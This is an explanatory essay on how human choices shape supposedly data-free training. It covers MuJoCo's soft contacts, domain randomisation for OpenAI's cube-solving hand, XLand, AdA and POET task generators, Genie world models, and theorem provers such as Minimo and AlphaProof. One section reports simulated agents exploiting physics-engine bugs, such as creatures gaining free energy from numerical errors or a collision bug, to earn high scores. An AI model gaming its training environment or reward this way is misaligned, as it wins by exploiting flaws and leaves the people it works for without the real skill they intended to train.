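Akkaya and colleagues built their simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces. With perfectly cubic pieces, the faces jammed too easily when slightly out of line, so the team bevelled the edges by 1.425 millimetres. Real cubes are also a little elastic. The team tried adding springs to imitate this, but found them unnecessary because MuJoCo approximates contacts as slightly soft, which had a similar effect.

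### Hard contact and soft contact

Contact is the most difficult thing for an engine to calculate. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, set out three laws for rigid objects that touch at a point:

1. **Objects push but do not pull or overlap.** If N is the force pressing them apart and s is the speed at which they separate, then N ≥ 0, s ≥ 0 and N × s = 0. This is the *Signorini condition*.
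2. **Friction has a limit.** The friction force is at most μN, where μ is the friction coefficient. This is Coulomb's law.
3. **Friction opposes sliding as strongly as it can.** A sliding object experiences the full force μN, directly against its motion. This is the *maximum dissipation principle*.

At each step, an engine finds which objects touch, calculates how they would move without contact forces, and then looks for forces that satisfy all three laws. This is difficult because the right forces depend on whether each contact will stick, slide or separate, which depends on the forces. Contacts also affect one another, as when several fingers hold one cube. There may also be many solutions; for example, the four legs of a rigid table can share its weight in different ways.

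MuJoCo solves an easier problem that always has exactly one solution. Roughly, it gives each contact the acceleration

a = d · a\* + (1 − d) · a₀, where a\* = −bv − kr.

Here a₀ is the acceleration without any contact force, and a\* is the acceleration of a damped spring that would correct the position error. In the spring formula, r is that error, v is the velocity at the contact, and k and b set the stiffness and damping. The engine enforces the contact more strictly as d increases. A value of 1 would make the contact perfectly hard, but MuJoCo requires d to be below 1.

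Suppose a block rests on a 20-degree slope with a friction coefficient of 0.5. Gravity accelerates it down the slope at 9.81 × sin 20° ≈ 3.36 m/s², and friction can counter up to 0.5 × 9.81 × cos 20° ≈ 4.61 m/s², so under the three laws the block stays where it is.

In MuJoCo, the block slowly creeps downhill. For friction, the engine has no record of where the block started, so k is zero and only the damping remains. The block settles at the speed where a is zero:

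v = (1 − d) g sin θ / (d b)

MuJoCo's default time constant of 0.02 seconds corresponds to a b of about 100 per second. With d = 0.95 and a single point of contact, the block slips at 1.8 millimetres per second, or about 11 centimetres in a minute. An agent trained in this simulation may learn to correct for slow slipping that does not occur with a real block. MuJoCo has an optional calculation that suppresses the slipping, but its documentation calls this an "ad-hoc correction" that can occasionally make a simulation unstable.

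MuJoCo's developers argue that hard and soft contact models are both approximations, and that soft contact can be more realistic because all materials deform. Le Lidec and colleagues reply that softness should be a property of the material, whereas MuJoCo sets it in proportion to how easily the objects move, which makes the calculation easier. The formula supports their objection. On a level floor, the block sinks until kr balances gravity, at a depth of (1 − d)g/(dk). This depth does not depend on the block's mass, so a 1-kilogram block and a 100-kilogram block both sink about 0.2 millimetres with the settings above. On a real soft surface, the heavier block would sink further. Deformation does not explain the creep either, since a rubber block on a slope bends a little and then stops.

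### How much the engines disagree

Le Lidec and colleagues compared the contact methods of several engines. They reprogrammed the methods in a single framework, so that other differences between the engines would not affect the results. In one test, a cube slid across a flat surface:

| Method | Engines that use it | Law it relaxes | Effect on the sliding cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction limit simplified to a pyramid | ODE, Bullet, PhysX, DART | Coulomb's law and maximum dissipation | Drifts sideways |
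| Convex problem | MuJoCo, Drake | Signorini condition | Bounces slightly |
| RaiSim's method | RaiSim | Maximum dissipation | Loses too little energy |
| All three laws | None of these by default | None | Loses energy as expected |

With the convex method, a sliding object hovers above the surface at a height of hμv, where h is the time step, μ the friction coefficient and v the speed. For a step of 1 millisecond, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, this is half a millimetre. The simulated behaviour therefore depends on the time step, which has no counterpart in the real world.

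When the researchers put a 1,000-kilogram cube on a 1-gram cube, the solvers that handle one contact at a time failed, including the one designed to satisfy all three laws.

Le Lidec and colleagues also simulated a four-legged robot with a conventional, hand-designed controller. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of method hardly affected the robot's speed. On bumpy, slippery ground, its speed soon differed considerably between methods. These tests compared simulations with one another, so they do not show which was closest to a real robot.

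The three laws are approximations. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017), Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues fitted six common models to recordings of real impacts. They found clear limitations in all six, and the best-fitting parameters were hard to interpret physically. A friction coefficient that makes a simulation accurate may therefore partly compensate for other errors in the model.

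### Learning the engine instead of the world

Training rewards whatever works in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because of an error. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects cases in which simulated evolution exposed bugs. Two of them involve the virtual creatures that the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved in the 1990s. Some swimming creatures twitched small body parts so fast that errors built up from one time step to the next, which gave them free energy and unrealistic speed. Some jumping creatures knocked two of their body parts together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. Reinforcement learning can find such errors too, because it also favours behaviour that scores well.

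An agent can also depend on a simulator without exploiting a bug. Akkaya and colleagues trained one version of their camera network on simulated images with a fixed appearance. It misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in real images. A version trained on images with varied lighting, colours and camera positions was off by 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in real images.

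The controller had a similar problem. In a simpler task, the hand had to turn a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times. A controller trained with variations that people had chosen for an earlier version of the robot averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real hand, so its simulation score was almost useless for predicting this failure.

### Automatic domain randomisation

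*Domain randomisation* varies a simulator's settings during training, so that the agent cannot rely on any one version of the physics. OpenAI's researchers had earlier chosen the ranges by hand, which took months of adjusting the simulation and testing on the robot. For the Rubik's cube, they developed *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), which widens the ranges as the agent improves:

1. Start with a single simulated world based on measurements of the real hand.
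2. Pick one setting, such as the size of the cube, and fix it at the top or bottom of its current range. Draw the other settings at random.
3. After 240 such trials for that limit, calculate the average number of subgoals the agent reached.
4. If the average is 20 or more, widen the range a little. If it is 10 or less, narrow it.

For example, the width of the cube was its normal width times e^(0.15λ), and ADR moved the limits of λ by 0.02 at a time. Each step changed the width by 0.3%, or less than a fifth of a millimetre. By the end of training, the width ranged from 49 to 66 millimetres, so each limit had moved by about 50 steps, which took at least 12,000 trials.

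ADR also varied friction, motor strength, tendon stiffness, delays, sensor noise and contact softness. By the end, the cube's mass ranged from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 m/s², a much wider range than the hand would meet on Earth. Wide ranges force the agent to infer which version of the physics it is in and adapt.

The controller appears to have learned to do this. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory or changed the physics. A separate network used the controller's memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

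For the final test on the real hand, the team started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, since this is about as difficult as solving it. The full sequence had 43 subgoals, of which 26 were rotations. Each controller had ten trials:

| Training | Face angles measured by | Average subgoals reached | Completed half | Completed all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-chosen ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
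| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |
| ADR, several months | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 | 1 |
| ADR, several months, widest ranges | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 | 2 |
| The same controller | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 | 0 |

The first two controllers had the same amount of training, so their scores give the fairest comparison of the methods, but the difference is weak evidence because each had only ten trials. The result is clearer on the block task, where ADR averaged 13.3 successes on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the hand-chosen ranges after equal training. The much higher scores in the later rows also reflect more computation and months of improvements by the team.

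ADR automated the choice of ranges, but people still chose which settings to vary, the formula for each one, and the thresholds of 10 and 20. ADR also cannot vary an effect that the simulator leaves out. To compensate, the team used neural networks with random parameters to push the cube and disturb the hand's movements. This worked better than training an opponent to create the disturbances, perhaps because the random networks produced more varied ones.

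Randomisation also left the form of the contact model unchanged. ADR varied how soft the contacts were, but every simulated world used MuJoCo's formula with d below 1, so the block in the slope example would creep in all of them, though at different speeds.

### Measured motors and newer engines

Engineers can also make a simulator more accurate by measuring the robot. In OpenAI's first simulation, the two outer joints of a finger bent at the same rate, which they do not do in the real hand. The team added simulated tendons and pulleys and fitted the settings to recordings of the real hand's movements. On a simplified cube with two movable faces, this raised the average from 4.8 to 14.3 rotations, though each version had only ten trials.

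Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots*, replaced part of the simulator with a neural network trained on measurements from the real robot. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, has 12 motors with built-in springs, and no existing formula described them accurately enough. The network predicted how these motors respond to commands. A controller trained in this simulator could then run the real robot and get it back on its feet after a fall.

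This is probably the best of these remedies where measurements are possible, because the information comes from the machine rather than a designer's guess. But Hwangbo and colleagues replaced only the motor model. They calculated contacts with the method later used in RaiSim, which relaxes the third law.

A simulator learned entirely from recorded motion could replace the contact formulas as well. But if the recordings showed people handling objects, training the hand in that simulator would no longer be free of human data.

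Newer engines have kept some of MuJoCo's choices. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes contacts that behave like damped springs, with settings that follow MuJoCo's conventions. *MuJoCo Integration* explains how another engine, Newton, passes its contact settings to MuJoCo. If a user gives no positive value for stiffness or damping, Newton uses MuJoCo's default time constant of 0.02 seconds. A choice made for one engine can therefore affect agents trained in others, even if the researchers training them never considered it.

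In September 2026, MuJoCo's developers introduced a method that remains stable even when a contact's spring is too stiff for the time step. By default, the method replaces such a spring with the stiffest one the time step can handle and adds extra damping. This makes simulations less likely to fail, but it also makes a contact's softness depend even more on the time step.

### Physics, convenience and the human hand

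The simulator contains a lot of human knowledge, such as the laws of motion and Coulomb's law of friction. It is human knowledge in the sense that people discovered it and wrote it down, but it is about the physical world rather than about people.

Objects creep on a slope, the mug has no hollow and the default is 0.02 seconds because the calculations must be fast and stable. An agent that learns to allow for these choices has learned about a computer program. The choices reveal very little about how people think, and they harm the robot more than they help it.

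The hand and the task are more closely connected to people. The Shadow hand imitates a human hand, including how the inner part of a finger bends before the outer part. The cube is a puzzle designed for human hands, and the scramble followed the rules of the World Cube Association, which governs human competitions. A controller trained on this task therefore learns what a hand like ours can do with an object of this size. This is knowledge of human anatomy, not of what people believe or want. The Kociemba solver worked out the moves, and the difficulty of doing so is the main reason people enjoy the cube.

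## XLand and other generated worlds: human choices in open-ended training

Automatic domain randomisation varied the physics around OpenAI's robot hand, but people had chosen the hand's task. In *open-ended learning*, a program generates the tasks as well. Researchers hope that an agent with an endless supply of new tasks will keep improving and become generally capable, instead of mastering a single game. Someone still writes the generator and decides which of its tasks are worth training on.

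DeepMind built one of the largest task generators, a 3D environment called XLand. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on about 700,000 XLand games without human demonstrations and tested on games it had never played.

### How XLand generates a task

Each task combines a world, a game and the other players. To make a world, the program fills a grid with ready-made tiles: flat floors at six heights, ramps and diagonal pieces. After placing a tile, it rules out neighbours that would not fit, so ramps connect properly. It then scatters black, purple and yellow objects. A grid of 9 × 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts.

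The game gives each player a goal, which the program builds from *predicates*, statements that are either true or false at a given moment. There are 212 of them, based on four relations:

| Relation | What it can connect | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Either of 2 players and any of 9 objects | 18 |
| Near (within 1 metre) | Two objects, or a player and an object | 36 + 18 = 54 |
| See | Two objects; a player and an object, in either direction; one player and the other | 36 + 36 + 2 = 74 |
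| On | A player or object and one of 6 floor colours | 66 |

A goal joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a player may have to either hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one or see the opponent. The player receives a reward of 1 for each step when its goal is true, and a game lasts 900 steps. Stooke and colleagues allowed at most three alternatives per goal, each with at most three predicates, so that people could understand the test games quickly. Even with these limits, about 200 predicates allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

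The XLand team measured how competitive a game is by taking all the combinations of true and false predicates in which at least one player gets a reward, and calculating the share in which some players get nothing. Hide-and-seek scores 1, because either the seeker sees the hider or the hider is safe. Combining predicates at random almost never produced such a game, so the team wrote a search that edits goals until the game reaches a chosen level of competitiveness. The team then used equal numbers of games from each level, so the variety in XLand is partly a human design.

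### What a small vocabulary can express

Suppose XLand had one player, a ball, a cube and only the relation "near". There would be three predicates: the player is near the ball, the player is near the cube, and the ball is near the cube. Each can be true or false, which gives 2³ = 8 situations. A goal specifies which of these earn a reward, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible goals. Two are useless because they reward every situation or none. The limit of three alternatives excludes a few others, such as rewarding the player whenever an odd number of the predicates is true, which takes four alternatives.

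Adding the relation "hold" gives two more predicates, 32 situations and up to 2³² ≈ 4.3 billion goals. But none of them can ask the player to:

- go to the ball first and then to the cube, because the reward depends only on the present situation;
- keep the ball exactly three metres away, because "near" has a single fixed distance;
- paint the cube, because no predicate mentions an object changing colour;
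- make another player believe that the ball is somewhere else, or help that player get what it wants, because no predicate describes beliefs or wishes.

The full version of XLand has the same gaps. More objects and larger worlds would multiply the number of tasks without filling those gaps. The agent might still learn something its goals cannot express. For example, if its goal is to get another player onto a certain floor, it may have to work out how that player reacts.

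### Choosing which tasks to train on

Most generated tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent to learn much from. Before using a task, the program therefore has the agent and a *control policy*, which acts at random, try it ten times each. It keeps the task if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely gets a high score.
2. The agent usually does better than the control policy.
3. The control policy gets a low score on average.

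In one example that the researchers give, a task fails the first test if the agent ever scores more than 450 out of 900.

The thresholds changed during training. Several agents trained side by side with different thresholds, and an agent that fell behind received a copy of a better agent's network and thresholds, with small random changes. Nobody set the final thresholds by hand, but the researchers decided how to judge which agents were better. At first they compared the share of validation tasks in which each agent got any reward, and later they compared agents' scores on the tasks where they did relatively badly.

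The researchers also shaped the set of worlds. One program altered worlds at random and tested each with an agent whose goal was always to reach a yellow object. It kept the worlds where the agent succeeded at least once but in fewer than half of 100 attempts. The researchers noticed that few of these worlds had central islands or narrow doorways, so they added more that did.

Without the three tests used to choose tasks, the agent's score at the 10th percentile of tasks fell by about 65%. The network's design also contained knowledge about the goals. The network estimated the value of each alternative separately, because a goal with several alternatives is worth at least as much as the best of them. Replacing this part with a simpler design lowered the score by about 30% in agents that already lacked the evolving thresholds.

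### Results on unseen tasks

Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents. Each generation after the first began by learning from the best agent of the previous one. They tested the final agent on 1,678 new combinations of a world and a game, with seven different co-players for each. It got some reward in 95% of these tasks. The rest were impossible, mostly because the agent had to make an uncooperative player hold an object or stand on a certain floor. In 90% of the tasks, the agent reached at least 82% of a reference score based on the best available agents.

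These tests came from the same kind of generator as the training tasks. For a different kind of test, the team wrote 42 tasks by hand, including capture the flag and king of the hill. The agent got some reward in 36 of them and averaged 585 over the whole set, at least 65% of the best possible score.

The failures show how the generator limited what the agent learned. In some hand-written worlds, the agent had to bridge a chasm, but it fell in and could not get out. The generator had never produced a place without an escape route, so the agent had no reason to learn to avoid such places. The agent never got a reward in six tasks, three of which involved leading or herding another player. In one of these three, the other player followed the agent, which only had to walk to the right floor. The agent didn't discover this on its own, but learned it after 30 minutes of extra training on the task.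 This is a small example of an agent learning to influence another's behaviour without human data, though the other player was a simple program.

### Hidden rules in AdA

DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), trained in a version of XLand where the order of actions could matter. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added *production rules*, which make some objects disappear and others appear when a condition is met. For example, a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid might turn into a black cube when they come close together. Sometimes the player can't see the rules and has to discover them by experiment.

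The generator works backwards from the goal:

1. Pick a goal, such as holding a black cube.
2. Add a chain of one to four rules that the player has to trigger in order to create the necessary objects.
3. Add up to ten irrelevant objects.
4. Add rules that destroy useful objects, so that trying everything is a bad strategy.
5. Hide some or all of the rules.

The agent gets several attempts at each task. The world resets after each attempt, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can use what it has discovered.

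AdA had to learn how to experiment, but the researchers had designed a world in which careful experiments help. They kept the rules the same between attempts, because otherwise remembering them would have been useless.

The new version also needed a way to choose among 25 billion stored tasks. The final agent used an archive of the 1,000 tasks on which its predictions were most wrong. The error at each step was

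|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|,

where r is the reward and V is the agent's estimate of future reward. This is the same kind of error that the noughts-and-crosses program used to correct its table. A new task entered the archive if its average error was larger than the smallest one there. The team chose this measure after comparing it with two others, and training with it worked much better than picking tasks at random.

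On 1,000 new tasks from the generator, AdA's score improved with more attempts in over 80% of cases. The researchers also compared AdA with 100 human players on 30 hand-written tasks, after the players had practised on 23 others. AdA improved at least as quickly as the players over the first few attempts. The comparison is better evidence of learning speed than of skill level, because the players reported delays in the game that may have lowered their scores.

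One task that people could solve and AdA could not was to push two objects together without touching or lifting either. The solution is to use a third object as a tool, but situations that call for this are extremely rare in XLand.

Bauer and colleagues also used scores on the hand-written tasks to choose the final agent's hyperparameters. They had written these tasks to represent situations that people find intuitive, so human ideas about which problems are natural influenced how AdA trained, even though it never trained on the tasks themselves. The comparison with people used the same tasks, which probably favoured AdA slightly.

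### POET and hide-and-seek

An earlier system called POET evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that cross them. It was introduced by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. It begins with one course and one walker and, as *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains, repeats three steps:

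1. Randomly alter some of the courses whose walkers score above a threshold, to create new courses.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
3. Try every walker on every course, and replace a course's walker with a copy of any that does better.

The third step helps because skills from one course can be useful on another. POET solved many courses that walkers could not learn by training on them directly, or through a series of courses that led straight to the hardest one. But it could vary only the types of obstacle its designers had included, such as gaps and stumps. The same group acknowledged in *Enhanced POET* (2020) that the limits of this environment had made it hard to judge the method's potential.

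OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents needed no rule for choosing tasks, because their opponents were also learning and became harder to beat. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) found six phases of strategy. For example, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers then learned to get over the walls with ramps. Nobody rewarded building or climbing, but the researchers had supplied boxes and ramps that the agents could move.

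The four systems leave different choices to people:

| System | What varies | Rule for keeping a task | What people set |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand | Worlds, goals and other players | The agent beats random play but rarely scores high | Tiles, predicates, mix of games, measure of progress |
| AdA | Also the production rules | The agent's predictions are among the most wrong | Form of the rules, measure of error, size of the archive |
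| POET | Types and sizes of obstacles | The course is new and neither too easy nor too hard | List of obstacles, thresholds, walker's body |
| Hide-and-seek | Layout and opponents' skill | None | The game, the objects and how they move |

Baker and colleagues argued that competition produced more "human-relevant skills" than rewarding agents for exploring. They also tested the agents on tasks meant to measure particular abilities. Here too, people judged which skills were relevant, although the agents had no human examples to copy.

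### Who decides what is interesting?

A generator can produce many games that are hardly worth learning separately. In XLand, a program can swap the colours of the spheres, cubes and pyramids independently. Each shape's three colours can be arranged in six ways, so one game can have up to 6³ = 216 versions that differ only in colour. The researchers used such swaps to produce more games easily, and excluded recoloured versions of test games from training so that no test game would be just a recoloured training game.

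The filters in XLand and AdA select for difficulty, which is only part of what makes a task interesting. An agent could spend years learning to arrange objects in arbitrary patterns, each just hard enough to pass the filter. Cowsik and colleagues avoided a similar problem by not rewarding their generator for strings that are merely hard to predict.

*OMNI* (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness, 2023) proposes asking a language model which tasks are interesting. The researchers argue that people cannot define this quality precisely, but that language models have picked up a sense of it from human text. Their method combines the model's judgement with a measure of how quickly the agent is improving at each task. It did better than choosing tasks at random or by learning progress alone. The second comparison removes only the language model, so it suggests that human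 ideas of interest helped. The result still depends on the tasks in the final test, since a different set of tasks could favour different ideas of what is interesting.

*OMNI* uses a language model to select tasks, which brings human data into the curriculum even if the agent never reads any text. The tasks may reflect what people find worthwhile, but an agent that sees only these tasks would struggle to infer why they were chosen, much as AlphaZero could not work out why chess has a fifty-move rule.

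### Worlds written by language models

In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), language models also write the environments as code. A model proposes a new task based on a few related ones from an archive. After it writes the code, a second check compares the task with the most similar ones in the archive to determine whether it is, for example, novel, surprising or worthwhile. The researchers modelled this on how scientists build on earlier work and check the literature before publishing.

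Code can express far more than XLand's predicates, such as a rule that a player must visit a ball before a cube, or a new kind of object. But the language model generates tasks based on human text and code, so a wider choice of tasks also brings in more human knowledge. If it writes a task about tidying a kitchen, the code has to specify what a kitchen contains and what counts as tidy. An agent trained on that task would learn a human convention through the environment and the reward. Language models can also introduce preferences when they write rewards for racing agents, but here they write the environment too. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) continues this line of work.

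### Worlds learned from video

Other generators learn how a world behaves instead of running code that someone wrote for it. In December 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) introduced Genie 2, which turns a single image into a 3D world that a person or an agent can explore with keyboard and mouse controls. Genie 3 followed in August 2025 and needs only a text description. According to TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, the user can change the world while it is running, for instance by adding a waterfall, but when it was announced the model could sustain only a few minutes of interaction.

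DeepMind wants to train agents in generated worlds because there is too little real-world data to prepare robots for every situation. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025) reports that Jack Parker-Holder, who also worked on AdA, hopes for a "Move 37 moment", when an agent finds a solution that no human would have thought of. The phrase refers to a famous move by AlphaGo.

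AlphaGo's successors found their moves under exact rules, whereas Genie 3 has to predict what happens next. The investment firm Glasswing Ventures writes in *The Next Generation of World Models* that Genie 3 has no hand-written physics engine and learned about motion from huge amounts of unlabelled video. If so, Genie 3 avoids the engineers' shortcuts in engines such as MuJoCo, but it may be wrong about anything its training videos rarely show. People also decide what to film and which videos to keep, so the videos probably overrepresent objects and events that interest them.

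Videos often show people too. If the people in a generated world move and react as they do in the videos, an agent can learn to predict them by acting in that world. A developer could describe this training as data-free, but the agent's knowledge of people would come from recordings of people, through the world model. XLand doesn't have this risk because its other players are agents or simple programs and its goals involve only objects, floors and players.

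Someone also has to set the agent's goals in a generated world. When DeepMind tested Genie 3 with an agent called SIMA, the researchers gave SIMA a set of goals. Genie 3 did not receive these goals and only simulated the results of the agent's actions.

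## Theorem provers: what formal languages and libraries carry

In a generated world such as Genie 3's, someone still has to decide what counts as success. In formal mathematics, a computer program can decide this by checking whether a proof is correct. This makes theorem proving appealing for data-free training, though people still write the axioms and definitions and usually choose the statements to prove.

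### How a proof checker provides a reward

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks definitions, theorems and proofs written in a formal language. In the proof assistant Lean, a statement is a *type*, which describes a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are true, then Q and P are true" is a function that receives a proof of P and a proof of Q and returns them in the opposite order. Lean's *kernel* mechanically checks that the function returns an object of the right type.

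Users rarely write such functions by hand. They give Lean commands called *tactics*, which change what remains to be proved, and Lean builds the function. An agent can treat this as a game in which the position is the known facts and remaining goals, each tactic is a move, and the game ends when no goals are left.

DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a goal splits into two parts that need 3 and 5 more tactics, only the longer part counts, and the return is −5 rather than −8. This encourages the agent to split a problem into equally hard parts. The preference for short, balanced proofs comes from the designers, since the kernel only checks whether a proof is correct.

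Unlike chess, mathematics has no fixed starting position. Its rules determine whether a proof is correct but not which statement to work on, as Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*.

### Minimo: conjectures from axioms alone

Poesia and colleagues built an agent called Minimo that sets its own problems. It uses one small neural network, with about 8.45 million parameters that start at random values, both to propose conjectures and to guide the search for proofs. The network has the same design as a language model, but it never trains on human text. Training has five rounds, and each goes as follows:

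1. The network writes 200 conjectures. A filter allows only symbols that can still lead to a well-formed statement, so even an untrained network produces valid conjectures.
2. The agent looks for a proof of each one with Monte Carlo tree search.
3. The program also collects whatever else the search proved. For example, the agent may conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0 and, while applying the axioms, arrive at a proof that 2 + 1 = 3. The program then stores this as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3.
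4. The program rates each proved statement by how likely the network considered the steps of its proof. The least likely 10% count as hard and the most likely 50% as trivial.
5. The network trains on the proofs and the rated statements, so that it can aim for hard conjectures in the next round.

Step 3 was essential because the agent could prove only 10–20% of its first conjectures. Without this step, the agent drifted towards easy conjectures, and in arithmetic it often proposed 0 = 0 with various unnecessary assumptions attached.

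Poesia and colleagues trained separate agents in three domains. The proofs of their own conjectures became longer:

| Domain | Average steps, early → late | Longest proof, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic ("and", "or", "not") | 2.75 → 4.21 | 5 → 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 → 3.35 | 4 → 7 |
| Groups | 2.67 → 5 | 4 → 9 |

The agents also got better at proving human-written theorems they had not seen in training. The theorems came from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Only the final arithmetic agent could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, where "+ 1" stands for the next number. The main part of its proof took 12 steps, compared with 7 in a proof by the researchers.

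### What people supplied to Minimo

Minimo comes close to the strict definition of data-free training, but people supplied its axioms. The axioms for its "groups" domain include the rule that a combined with b equals b combined with a, so the agent could never explore the many groups that break this rule. The arithmetic axioms omit two of the usual ones, that zero does not follow any number and that different numbers have different successors. A world with a single number, which is its own successor, satisfies all of Minimo's arithmetic axioms. The equation 2 + 1 = 0 is true in that world, so the agent could not have disproved it.

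The axiom files also contain advice on how to use the axioms. Most are marked for use either forwards, to derive new facts from known ones, or backwards, to replace the goal with simpler goals. Induction, for instance, is marked for backward use only. Mathematicians know from experience to use it this way, but the direction is not part of the axiom's meaning. Poesia and colleagues also supplied the proof language, with its rules for equality, the grammar for conjectures and the definition of a hard problem. They used the human theorems only as a test, and chose ones that an agent could reasonably prove without lemmas (proved statements that help to prove others).

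This restriction was necessary because Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and never adds a theorem to its library. Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them. The agent therefore made its conjectures harder mainly by making them longer. In the groups domain, the conjecture with the longest proof was

if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))),

where e is the element that leaves others unchanged. It is true, but few mathematicians would want to know it.

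Later work tries to find theorems worth keeping. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that starts from axioms and one rule of inference. The researchers test its theorems by measuring whether they help provers based on language models. An earlier system by Kasriel and colleagues instead asked a language model whether its theorems looked useful, so human judgement entered through the evaluation.

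### Human theorems without human proofs

In *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) took the opposite approach to Minimo's, keeping a large human library but hiding its proofs from the prover. They used the library of the proof assistant HOL Light, which covers topics such as topology and calculus. At each step, the prover chose a tactic and selected theorems to use with it from an average of about 10,000 earlier ones. It trained on the proofs it found for 10,214 theorems, and the researchers tested it on 3,225 others.

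An untrained network rarely picks useful theorems, so it proves almost nothing and has few proofs to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore added some theorems that shared rare symbols with the goal. A symbol that appears in n of the library's N theorems has the weight log(N/n). In a library of 10,000 theorems, a symbol that appears in 10 has a weight of 6.9, while one that appears in half has a weight of 0.7. After each success, the program removed any theorems the proof didn't need and trained the network on the rest.

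| Training | Test theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Human proofs only | 49.95% |
| Own proofs only, without the added theorems | 7.0% |
| Own proofs only, with the added theorems | 56.3% |
| Human proofs and own proofs, with the added theorems | 59.9% |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because those runs differed only in whether they used human proofs, which added 3.6 percentage points. The prover trained only on human proofs is harder to compare because it did not learn from its own attempts, while each of the provers that did used over 25 years of processor time.

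Human proofs were therefore largely replaceable, but the prover still depended on people's choice of theorems. It could use every earlier theorem in the library, and people had put many of them there because a later proof needed them. Stating the right lemmas before a difficult theorem is part of the work of proving it. The human proofs also had a small indirect influence, because the researchers compared three ways of counting symbols and kept the one that best picked out the theorems those proofs used, much as Cowsik and colleagues used web text to help choose settings.

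### AlphaProof: human problems, then self-generated proofs

AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, combines a search like AlphaZero's with a great deal of human material. Like the strongest mathematical systems of 2026, it is built on a language model. Its training had four stages:

1. **Human text.** A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of computer code and mathematical writing.
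2. **Human proofs.** It imitated about 300,000 individual proof steps from mathlib, Lean's main library.
3. **Human problems.** Another language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its successes. Steps from mathlib still made up 10% of the training examples.

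The translator had learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand. It correctly translated only 60% of a set of 50 Olympiad problems, but its errors did not corrupt the reward, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that the agent can prove or disprove.

A program chose which statements to try, giving priority to those that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not on others. Hubert and colleagues call such problems "interesting", but the rule measures difficulty, as the filters in XLand do. The original million problems, which reflected human interests, had already determined the topics.

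AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. With a separate system for the geometry problem, DeepMind reached a silver-medal score. Experts translated the five problems into a formal language by hand, and they could not finish one of them on the first day. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof also trained for two or three days on variants of that problem. A language model wrote many of the variants by following 791 examples of strategies that people have long taught to students, such as simplifying, generalising or looking for an analogy.

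Reinforcement learning clearly added a lot, since success on unseen problems rose steadily during the fourth stage. But Hubert and colleagues did not report a run without the first two stages, so it's unclear how far AlphaProof could have got without human text and proofs. The provers differ as follows, from least to most human material:

| Prover | Statements to prove | Lemmas available | Human proofs in training | Human text in training |
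|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Its own | None | No | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, own proofs only | Human | Human library | No | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, both kinds of proof | Human | Human library | Yes | No |
| AlphaProof | Machine translations of human problems | Human library | Yes | Yes |

### What mathlib contains besides true statements

Every theorem in mathlib follows from Lean's axioms, but so do infinitely many others that nobody has added. The library therefore also records people's choices about what to include, which logic does not determine.

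The most basic choice is which concepts to define. When DeepMind built AlphaProof, mathlib's geometry lacked concepts such as the incircle of a triangle, so it was impractical even to state many Olympiad geometry problems. DeepMind therefore used a separate system for them. The team also added a few definitions and about 100 elementary theorems of its own, many of which are now part of mathlib.

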